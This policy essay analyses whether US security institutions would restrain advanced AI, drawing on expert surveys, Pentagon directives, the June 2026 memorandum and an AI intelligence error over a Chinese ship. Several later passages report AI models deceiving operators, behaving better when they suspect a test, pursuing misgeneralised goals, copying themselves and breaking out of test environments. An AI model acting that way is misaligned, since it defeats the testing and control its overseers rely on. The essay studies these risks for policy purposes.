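Gladstone is a contractor, but two official advisory bodies studied the subject at about the same time. The State Department's International Security Advisory Board published a report on AI, arms control and nonproliferation in November 2023. According to ExecutiveGov, Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control, had requested the report, and its subjects included nuclear proliferation, biological and chemical threats, autonomous weapons and export controls. Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) reports that the board found AI could help the United States detect hostile nuclear programs early, but was also "likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development". These findings concern how people might use AI for or against WMD, not whether AI might escape its users' control.

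A year later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used the nuclear comparison for the opposite purpose. The first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk, a trade publication, quotes the commission's description of AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". "Acquiring" implies that whoever builds such a system will also possess it, as a country possesses a bomb. But a system that outperforms the best human minds at every task would also outperform its overseers, and the recommendation leaves that problem to whoever runs the program.

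SCSP, a technology policy group, made a case similar to the commission's in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, which urges "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project to ensure American domination of AGI. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners and noted a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China and little interest in regulation.

### Forbidding it or owning it

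Calling something a weapon of mass destruction describes how much harm it could do, but does not settle who may have it. Most states have renounced biological and chemical weapons, whereas the nuclear powers keep their own arsenals and try to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. An official who accepts the comparison could therefore conclude either that nobody should build superintelligence or that the United States must build it first.

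Whether the comparison to weapons of mass destruction supports forbidding advanced AI or owning it depends mainly on where the danger is thought to come from. If it comes from the user, as with weaponization, the United States can benefit from a system that would be dangerous in China's hands, and the sensible policy is to own it and deny it to others. If the danger comes from the system itself, ownership gives no protection. Both Gladstone reports describe both dangers, so neither argues purely for forbidding or for owning. The 2024 plan bars a company from training the largest models until a regulator is satisfied. The 2025 plan shifts the burden of proof to those who want to stop, since the project goes ahead until someone in authority halts it.

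Expectations about China help explain the move. In 2024 Gladstone hoped to extend American rules to the world by treaty, although Mowshowitz complained that Gladstone did not explain why China would sign. In 2025 Harris and Harris wrote that "no national security professional we’ve spoken to" took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They cite Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and China's refusal to discuss its nuclear buildup. Harris and Harris might accept a deal that required no trust because monitoring devices inside AI chips enforced it, but they think those devices are years away.

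Harris and Harris's reasoning matches the trust dilemma. Nearly all the risk estimates they collected are above the roughly 9 percent at which mutual restraint became stable in the worked example, but they believe the race "is already on". The case for owning superintelligence therefore depends more on doubt that China would hold back than on confidence that the technology can be controlled. Better evidence that China would hold back could undermine that case even if nobody's estimate of the danger changed.

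Security officials may also interpret a call to stop AI research as a call to take it over. A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, told Harris and Harris that if legislators knew how compromised one AI company might be, there would be "a significant appetite to shut this all down". Harris and Harris explain in a note that he meant moving the most sensitive research out of vulnerable companies, not ending it.

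### How far the comparison holds

Advanced AI resembles weapons of mass destruction in how much harm it could do and how hard that harm would be to undo. Training a frontier model also requires large numbers of specialized chips, which few companies can make, much as a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. TIME reports that Gladstone considered control of this hardware possibly the "most important requirement" for long-term safety. Among weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons are the closest match on loss of control, since the people who start an epidemic cannot control how it spreads.

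The biggest difference between AI and weapons of mass destruction is that people want AI for purposes other than weapons. Jenkins's *Revitalizing Arms Control* (2023) notes that AI is a general-purpose technology with no clear boundary between civilian and military uses, and that military applications taken from civilian sources may lack the "fingerprints" that inspectors look for. RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2025) adds that private companies drive AI innovation and that the technology spreads quickly. The US government also promotes AI exports, which governments do not do with nerve gas. According to Akin Gump, one of Trump's July 2025 orders set up a program to promote American AI around the world. An agency that proposed WMD-style limits would face opposition from industry and the rest of its own government.

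AI is also easier to copy. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can duplicate them, and safety features are easy to remove. Edouard Harris told TIME that after such a release "all you can do is just take the damage". The chip bottleneck may weaken too, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. If, purely for illustration, the computation needed halved every year, an 18-month breakout time would shrink to nine months after one year, and a capability that once required a top-tier model would be within reach one tier lower in a little over three years. The regulator would have to keep lowering its thresholds, which would bring more and more ordinary research under regulation. Gladstone acknowledged that controlling AI through computation might eventually become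 impractical.

There is also no clear line between safe and dangerous AI systems. A treaty can list forbidden chemicals, but AI models differ by degrees, and Mowshowitz notes Gladstone's own warning that tests cannot cover everything a model might do. A training threshold is easy to enforce because it does not depend on what a model can do, but for the same reason it will restrict some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

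Harris and Harris add that most of the power of nuclear weapons comes from their ability to destroy, whereas a small group with a controllable superintelligence "might be able to reshape the world directly". This difference makes the problem worse, because the superintelligence's owner would be tempted to use it every day, and each use would be another chance for it to do something the owner did not intend.

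Some critics object to the security framing altogether. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments use the language of national security to adopt AI faster and accept lower safety standards, leaving military systems and infrastructure with flaws that adversaries can exploit. This objection is stronger against the commission's program than against Gladstone's licensing plan, which would have raised safety standards. But even Harris and Harris expect geopolitical competition to put pressure on their project to deploy systems before it can control them.

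Jeremie Harris told GZERO that AI is "a different kind of challenge" from biotechnology or nuclear weapons, but that chips and software offer ways to check compliance and target rules narrowly. Other researchers would treat AI as a hazardous industry. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to write a "national security case" for each frontier system before deploying it, and to report any event that weakened a claim in that case. Such a regime suits a technology with large civilian benefits, and security agencies already know how incident reporting works. But developers will already have built the system by the time the case is due.

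## What national security practitioners say they believe

Both Gladstone reports relied on private conversations, so it is hard to tell how widely officials share the reports' concerns. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked people with national security experience more than 70 questions. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) published the answers that September in *AI and the Future of National Security*. They know of no earlier public data on what this community thinks about AI.

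### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. About 87 percent work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and respondents include former under secretaries and retired generals. Of those with government experience, 47 percent had served in the Department of Defense, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President and 21 percent in an intelligence agency. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author of the survey, said her organization had found this group "very difficult to reach" (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

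These people are not typical of the institutions they served in. IST recruited them through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. About 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent deal with AI's risks and opportunities in their current jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. A larger sample from the same networks would have the same slant, although the foreword suggests that the sample size guards against bias. The published results also combine current officials with former ones, who can speak more freely but no longer write budgets or threat assessments.

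The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey and partnered with IST on it, campaigns for limits on AI. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST states that its funders do not determine its conclusions, and nothing in the results suggests that the counts are wrong. But the funding is a reason to check how IST describes the results, and some of its descriptions overstate them.

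The survey covered people who already work on AI, so it cannot establish how worried the average senior military officer is. But if even this group does not clearly favor restraint, the wider security establishment probably doesn't either.

### How likely they think loss of control is

The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and 87 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 percent. According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape human control in that time. That is inconsistent with the median of 33 percent, which means that at least half of them thought AI probably would not escape.

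"Outside human control" is also a broad phrase. It might cover an AI agent that ignored its limits for an afternoon before its operators shut it down, which Stix and colleagues would class as only a deviation. The respondents' other answers suggest that many were thinking of something less than a disaster. Only 26 percent thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050. Most chose lower figures, typically between 1 and 5 percent, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

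Few of them regard advanced AI as science fiction, although Rendall and colleagues expected policymakers to treat superintelligence that way. The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032 and AI far beyond that level by 2038, although 20 respondents said AI would never go far beyond human level. Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI.

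But they worry more about what people will do with AI. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72 percent of respondents included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI, the passive route to loss of control, tied for third at 39 percent. Most respondents therefore take loss of control seriously, but as one of several dangers and usually not the main one.

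### How much risk they would accept

IST also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. About 35 percent of respondents put the limit below 1 percent, while 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. 24 percent were too uncertain to give a figure.

Anyone modeling an AI race has to assume a limit like this. By the threshold rule given earlier, a limit below 1 percent implies that a catastrophe is more than 99 times as bad as leadership is good, and a limit of 20 percent implies it is only four times as bad. Respondents may not have reasoned this way, but their answers suggest that security professionals disagree about the stakes at least as much as about the odds of catastrophe.

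The survey's best-known result compares each person's limit with the same person's estimate of the risk. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. The head counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| Estimated risk of catastrophe | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range than the person's limit | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
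| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No concrete answer to one or both questions | 55 | | 50% |

The first two rows add up to the 61 percent who put the risk at or above the level they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, describes this group as "a majority of national security experts", although it was 34 people out of 111. One passage in the study goes further, stating that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their limit, but this is true of only 45 percent of those who answered. Another nine people gave the same range for the risk and their limit, so their answers don't show which was higher.

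Taken literally, the answers of the 25 people in the first row mean that they believe the pursuit of AI leadership already carries an unacceptable risk. This is the closest the survey comes to finding support for restraint, but it still falls short. They estimated the risk of catastrophe from any source, including a terrorist's use of AI or a Chinese system that escapes, and American restraint might do little to prevent either. Someone could therefore consider the risk unacceptable and still conclude that the United States should stay ahead.

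### What they want governments to do

Respondents' policy preferences were much milder than their risk estimates. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed, a difference of about three people between the last two groups. Only 12 percent, or roughly 13 people, strongly prioritized safety, so at least 12 of the 25 respondents whose risk estimates exceeded their own limits did not choose the most cautious answer.

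Given four combinations of purpose and autonomy, only 10 percent of respondents would prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. General-purpose systems with low autonomy and narrow systems with high autonomy each drew 28 percent. The leading companies are building the combination that respondents were least likely to prioritize. A security institution with these preferences might spend its own money on narrower tools. But respondents were not asked what companies should be allowed to build, so the result does not show that they want to forbid general-purpose, highly autonomous systems.

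Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10 percent were opposed. Such agreements could restrict autonomous drones without affecting how anyone trains a frontier model. Limits on use were more popular, with 96 percent agreeing that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Support for arms control did not come with much confidence that it would work. When respondents rated ways of reducing catastrophic risk, international coordination came last. Only 44 percent considered it effective, compared with 79 percent for testing and evaluating models. (The study elsewhere gives 74 percent for testing, which does not change the order.) Some of those who gave qualified answers on arms control doubted that anyone could design or enforce an agreement, and others wanted nonbinding norms first. An official who favors a treaty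 but expects it to fail has not met the condition about rivals, and will probably put more effort into testing, which doesn't require anyone else's consent.

None of the 58 published findings comes from a question about halting, pausing or capping AI development. IST did not publish the questionnaire, so it may have asked such a question without reporting the results, but the published results do not show how many respondents favor restraint. Some respondents raised the matter unprompted in written comments. A few wanted to move resources into "'arms control' measures" even if that reduced capability somewhat, while others stressed winning the competition. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list whether "to race or restrain" among the points of disagreement.

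Two questions would have been more useful than another estimate of risk: whether the United States should accept a verified limit on training if China did too, and what it should do if China refused. People who answered yes to the first and "keep going" to the second would be in a trust dilemma. Those who answered no to the first would prefer to race whatever China did, so they would gain little from a treaty.

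The Future of Life Institute did not use the results to call for a halt either. At the launch, its national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, asked for better cyber defenses for small utilities, detailed talks with China, and a search for useful steps the executive branch could take without Congress. These requests may reflect what he thought the audience would accept.

### Why judgment has not become action

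In the foreword, retired Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, present a "gap between judgment and action" as the finding that underlies all the others. They think security practitioners have largely judged AI correctly, but their institutions have failed to act on that judgment.

The written comments help explain how this could happen. If an agency heard that a new model had deceived its operators, it would first have to verify the report, but respondents complained that the government has no independent means of testing AI systems. The agency would then need people who could judge how serious the behavior was, and respondents described senior officials as short of technical expertise. Finally, someone would have to decide what to do, but respondents knew of no threshold or procedure for turning a warning sign into a decision. Gladstone had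 run into a version of this last problem when officials told it that another team was responsible.

At the first two steps, the agency would have to rely on the companies that sell the systems. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, treated this dependence as one of the survey's key results because it leaves the government unable to check AI companies' claims and exposed to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the officials meant to oversee it. One respondent wrote that the lack of knowledge lets companies shape policy "in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest."

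Officials who depend on vendors can miss a loss of control. A company may play down a problem in its own product, or it may report the problem honestly and not be believed, because officials have learned to discount its claims. Several respondents already saw the industry's claims as hype, and one complained that companies promise everything while their models "fail drastically" in national security settings. Someone with that experience could easily mistake a warning about a dangerously capable model for advertising. Independent testing would help with both problems.

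Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed during the survey, provides for some of the independent testing that respondents wanted but sets no procedure for acting on the results.

Official policy also differs from the respondents' views on how much risk to take. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Only 2 percent of respondents strongly prioritized speed. Nearly half of those with government experience had served in the department that issued the strategy, so it probably does not simply reflect what the department's experts think. Political leaders set the direction, and better testing alone would not change it.

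But many of the respondents' complaints were about slowness, whereas the foreword assumes that the missing action is caution. Respondents most often named speed of response as the main gap in the country's defenses against AI threats (59 percent). Many wanted faster procurement, and some blamed "a culture that confuses caution with control" for holding back the military's use of AI. One thought that leaders had already paid too much attention to risk. An institution that acted on all these judgments might become safer by testing its systems more carefully, but it would not be practicing restraint, because it would also buy more of them, sooner.

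The written comments are weaker evidence than the percentages. IST seldom reports how many people made a given point, and it used language models to help find themes in the comments, though its staff then read the full responses. Opinions may also have changed since the survey closed on July 15, shortly before several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments.

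### How the Council on Foreign Relations survey compares

A second survey overlapped with IST's in time and covered some of the same ground. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, collected between April 30 and June 16, 2026, from members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy organization, and of a network of similar institutes abroad. Only 12 percent of the 232 people who gave details about themselves worked in national government, so the survey represents people who discuss foreign policy more than those who run security institutions.

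The two groups were similarly doubtful about international cooperation. More than 80 percent of the Council's respondents expected AI governance in 2035 to be more fragmented than coherent. The largest share thought that a binding agreement, if one emerged, would come from a deal between the United States and China. Both groups also expected AI to make conflict between great powers more likely. Some 54 percent of IST's respondents thought it would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and Brandt and Segal list loss of control of autonomous systems among the reasons their respondents gave. The corresponding item in the Council on Foreign Relations questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, refers to weapons that act "without adequate human control", which is a narrower problem than a frontier model that nobody can shut down.

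Only 5 percent of the Council's respondents expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI, which supports the low opinion IST's respondents had of government readiness. Regulatory capture also appears in both surveys. The Council offered it as one of several answers, whereas IST's respondents raised it in their own words, which makes it more likely that they had seen it themselves.

The Council did not ask about halting development either. It did ask how likely it is that a treaty with verification will bind states on the development or deployment of frontier AI by 2035, which is closer to the subject than anything in IST's published results. But the answers show what respondents expect, and someone who badly wanted such a treaty could still call it very unlikely.

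In the Council on Foreign Relations' survey, more than 70 percent of respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. Respondents rated each event separately and never compared the events' likelihoods, so *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* is wrong to present this result as agreement that an accident is the most likely trigger for change. More than 60 percent also expected an accident to concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands. If they are right, governments might respond to an accident by restricting who may build advanced AI while letting the approved builders continue.

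## Why armed forces want AI they can control, and how far that leads to limits

Armed forces value controllability, meaning that a weapon or system does what its commanders order and nothing else. An officer can therefore object to AI that disobeys without believing in superintelligence. Loss of control over a frontier model would be an extreme failure of controllability, which might lead a military that insists on it to favor restraint. In the United States, this insistence has led mainly to limits on use, which compete with strong incentives to move fast.

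### Why commanders want control

Commanders answer for what their troops and weapons do. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, anyone who authorizes or operates an autonomous weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. A court cannot punish a weapon, so an officer who fields one that picks its own targets takes the blame for choices he or she may be unable to predict.

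A weapon that misidentifies a target can also kill people on its own side. In 2003, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, attributes decades of investment in testing to such incidents.

The worst mistakes could start a war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported a missile in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system's satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as a launch. An essay from the Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon research center, draws the usual lesson that people need time to check an alert before acting on it. It warns that military AI now makes this harder in all nine nuclear-armed states.

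Commanders hesitate to rely on a system that may not obey. CNAS argues that until recently AI models were not capable enough for the most important military work, but that trust will become the main obstacle as they improve. Agencies already limit what their AI systems can see and do. A planning system, for example, has no authority to carry out its plans. CNAS expects growing pressure to relax these limits, because a capable system is more useful with wider access.

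Some officers have also imagined AI systems that disobey outright. In 2023 the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, caused a media frenzy by describing a thought experiment in which a drone turned on its operators (DefenseScoop, 2023). CNAS adds that models absorb such stories in training, which might make real military systems slightly more likely to do the same.

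### What Directive 3000.09 requires

An autonomous weapon, as the directive uses the term, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. A new weapon of this kind goes through five steps:

1. The responsible service determines whether the weapon needs senior review or falls under an exemption.
2. Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
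3. Developers build and test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
4. Before fielding, senior officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the one for research.
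5. After fielding, the service monitors it. If its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the original approval no longer covers it, it goes back to step 2.

The exemptions from senior review are broad. They cover weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen, and operator-supervised defenses that protect bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles.

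The directive's central requirement is that every weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. It does not require a person to approve each shot. The Pentagon kept the phrase when it revised the 2012 directive, and CNAS (2023) called it a centerpiece of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticized the revision for keeping significant loopholes and noted that it does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

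Step 2 is the closest thing in these rules to a limit on development, since three officials can reject a weapon before formal development starts. The Pentagon thus accepts the principle of asking permission first, at least from its own leaders. But the directive covers only weapon systems, and it excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and all other autonomous systems that are not weapons. A frontier model in a company's data center is not a weapon system, and the ability that CNAS worries about most, hacking its way out and copying itself elsewhere, is a cyber capability. The Pentagon's most detailed rules on machine autonomy therefore do not cover the systems most likely to cause loss of control.

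### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), the directive on AI in the national security agencies. It gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare.

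The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". Operators who lose control of an AI lack almost exactly this ability. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. An official who wanted to argue that loss of control is the military's business could therefore cite the president's policy. But the requirement covers only AI that agencies adopt, not everything that companies build.

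The same memorandum requires agencies to give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay", and it gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that new models arrive faster. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the overall change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to adoption. The White House evidently sees no conflict between fast adoption and control, and there is none if the models turn out to be controllable.

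### Nuclear launch decisions

In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee backed language to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Almost all the practitioners in the IST survey agreed with that principle, and accepting it would require little change from the armed forces, since few officers want to hand over that decision. Written rules would still help. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025), Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said that, as far as his organization could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on using AI in nuclear command and communications.

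A rule that humans must make the launch decision does not limit how AI may influence them. The New Republic argues that reassurances about keeping a human in the loop have drawn attention away from "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable an enemy's missiles before they are launched. If AI makes such operations easier, an enemy may fear losing its missiles and launch them early, even if no machine on either side has the authority to launch. Like any limit on use, the rule also does not restrict what AI companies may train.

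### Why the Pentagon ranks speed first

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to create an "AI-first" force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented it as covering everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The strategy accepts the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning that AI systems may pursue the wrong objectives, on the grounds that moving too slowly is riskier.

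Analysts who worry about alignment do not necessarily reject this ranking. CNAS describes the urgency of recent policy as "appropriate" and argues only that alignment will matter more as models improve. The disagreement is partly about which systems the ranking covers, since it is easier to defend for a program that sorts maintenance records than for a model that can break into secure networks.

The main reason for speed is fear that a rival will take the lead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that when more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development that year, people inside and outside the Trump administration replied, "What about China?" They believed that the United States was only about six months ahead. On that estimate, a six-month pause that China did not join would use up the entire lead.

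Careers and budgets push the same way. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in the peacetime military. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology. Each service will add its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command needs staff, money and programs, and officers who hope to rise in it will probably do so by fielding autonomous weapons rather than rejecting them.

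Outside critics also tend to treat review as delay. When the Pentagon moved its AI office into its research organization, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* objected that AI would have to go through the slow administrative and budget process. Pentagon officials defended the move by promising that it would not "create additional review layers", rather than by presenting extra review as a benefit.

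Failures do not necessarily weaken these incentives. In late February 2026, an American missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its systems did not share information. The proposed remedy was more AI, which may be reasonable, since software could have found the note. But this means an institution can learn from a disaster and still rely more on AI afterward.

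The defense authorization act for 2026 told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare policy for AI systems more advanced than any that now exist, including artificial general intelligence. The committee's report to Congress is due at the end of January 2027. Senior officers could naturally use the committee to ask whether anyone should build a system that nobody can control. But its task is to advise on how the Pentagon should adopt and govern these more advanced systems, and it has no power over what companies train. The act as a whole favors adoption. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a Pentagon research institute, says the act builds AI and autonomous technologies into a range of defense programs.

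### Who the Pentagon thinks should set limits

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose Claude models it was already using, over the company's restrictions on military use. Anthropic's concerns included fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he wanted to give every AI company "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy (Fortune, 2026). Michael's office is also one of the three that must approve an autonomous weapon before development, so he was objecting to a supplier setting limits rather than to having limits at all.

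The June memorandum made this position policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year.

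The Pentagon has a good reason for this policy, since a commander does not control a system that its supplier can switch off in the middle of a battle. But a developer that discovered dangerous behavior in its own model might want to shut it down at once, and under this policy it could do so only if the government agreed. For the military, controllability means control by the chain of command, so it can conflict with safeguards that depend on someone else. The Pentagon would probably object for similar reasons to a civilian regulator or a foreign inspector with power over its models. It would more readily accept limits set by the president or its own leaders.

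CNAS traces the dispute partly to different views about how to handle unreliable or misaligned models. If the two sides had agreed that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose targets on its own, they could have accepted a temporary limit and argued later about who should lift it.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the false report had circulated that spring, during the war with Iran. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes the accounts of CNN's sources.

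An analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced a false finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format made it look like ordinary analysis. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation.

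This account depends on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to Agence France-Presse, whose story ran in The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) goes further in The Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, arguing that the incident could have led to human extinction. Biddle relies on CNN's reporting, which supports the claim that the US nearly boarded the ship, but we can only guess whether China would have responded to a boarding with force.

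The incident was not a loss of control, because people were able to stop what followed from the chatbot's wrong answer. Directive 3000.09 would not have applied, since a chatbot that helps write reports is not a weapon system. A rule requiring a human in the loop would not have prevented the error either. An analyst asked the question, officers planned the interception, and officials finally caught the mistake. The military lacked a shared way to check AI-generated intelligence before anyone acted on it. CNN found that organizations used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verification.

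Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, responded within days by asking for inspector general investigations. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their warning that a "'Move Fast and Break Things' approach" risks grave miscalculations. They asked investigators to look for undisclosed failures in AI-enabled targeting. They also wanted better standards for intelligence and more oversight, but did not ask for limits on building AI.

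There is no public sign that the incident changed Pentagon policy. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command twelve days after CNN's story. A week later, the Pentagon launched a trial of AI to help manage classified information, in response to a memo that attributed "dysfunction" to outdated procedures, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If the military can blame a near-accident on poor checking, it will probably do no more than improve its checks.

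### When a wish for control would lead to limits on development

Testing may not be enough to show that a frontier model is controllable. Engineers can work out what conventional software will do by reading its rules, but a neural network learns its behavior from data, and nobody can reliably predict that behavior by inspecting the network. CNAS describes an AI agent that researchers trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a series of obstacle courses. When they moved the coin, the agent kept going right. It had learned to go right instead of to reach the coin, but it passed every earlier test because both objectives had produced the same behavior.

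More capability does not fix this kind of fault. It can make a clumsy targeting system more accurate, but it also makes a system that has learned to pursue the wrong targets better at hitting them. Testing may miss the fault, because a model may notice that it is being tested and behave better. In some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, gave signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for the model before it. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, it misbehaved more often. War makes testing harder still, because enemies deliberately create situations that the testers did not foresee.

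An armed force that accepts all this can pay for better methods of control. The June memorandum directs agencies to prioritize research on steerability and controllability, but it provides no money for it. Such research could be valuable because, as CNAS notes, companies competing for market share find it hard to justify devoting scarce staff and computing power to future alignment problems. A military customer could pay for work they neglect.

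Success would also remove a reason for holding back. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system seriously disobeys once in every 10,000 tasks and that a command gives it 1,000 tasks a day. It will disobey about once every ten days. If research halves the failure rate and the command responds by giving the system ten times as many tasks, it will disobey about once every two days, five times as often as before, even though each task is safer. A real command might be more careful, but the incentives described above favor using a trusted system more. The greater danger is that officials take a run of good test results as proof that the problem is solved, and then give the system powers that they cannot easily take back.

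A desire for control would lead officials to favor restraint only if they concluded that no available method can make a certain kind of system controllable, or show that it is. As long as they expect a fix, they will fund it instead. CNAS's evidence does not show that a fix is out of reach. CNAS reports that developers are making uneven progress, with some newer models misbehaving less than older ones while also being more capable.

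Officials would also have to believe that the system is dangerous even before anyone fields it. If the danger began only on the battlefield, a commander could choose not to use the system. But in CNAS's example of a model that copies itself to outside computers, the developer might lose control during testing, before the armed forces had seen the model. Although this was not a pressing concern in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' networks during internal tests, which makes it harder to argue that danger starts with deployment.

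Rivals remain the hardest obstacle to limits. A general who thinks that Chinese engineers might control a system that American engineers cannot has a reason to keep trying, but would lose that reason after concluding that nobody can control it. CNAS's account gives some support to that conclusion, since it traces misalignment to training methods common across the industry rather than to one company's mistakes. But while the question is open, an official may reasonably fear that the other side will solve the problem first.

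Whether armed forces would support a limit on AI systems that are both general and highly autonomous also depends partly on how much capability they would give up. They would lose little if narrower or less autonomous systems, which respondents to the IST survey tended to prefer, could do most military jobs nearly as well, but far more if the general, highly autonomous systems turned out to be the best at planning campaigns and breaking into networks.

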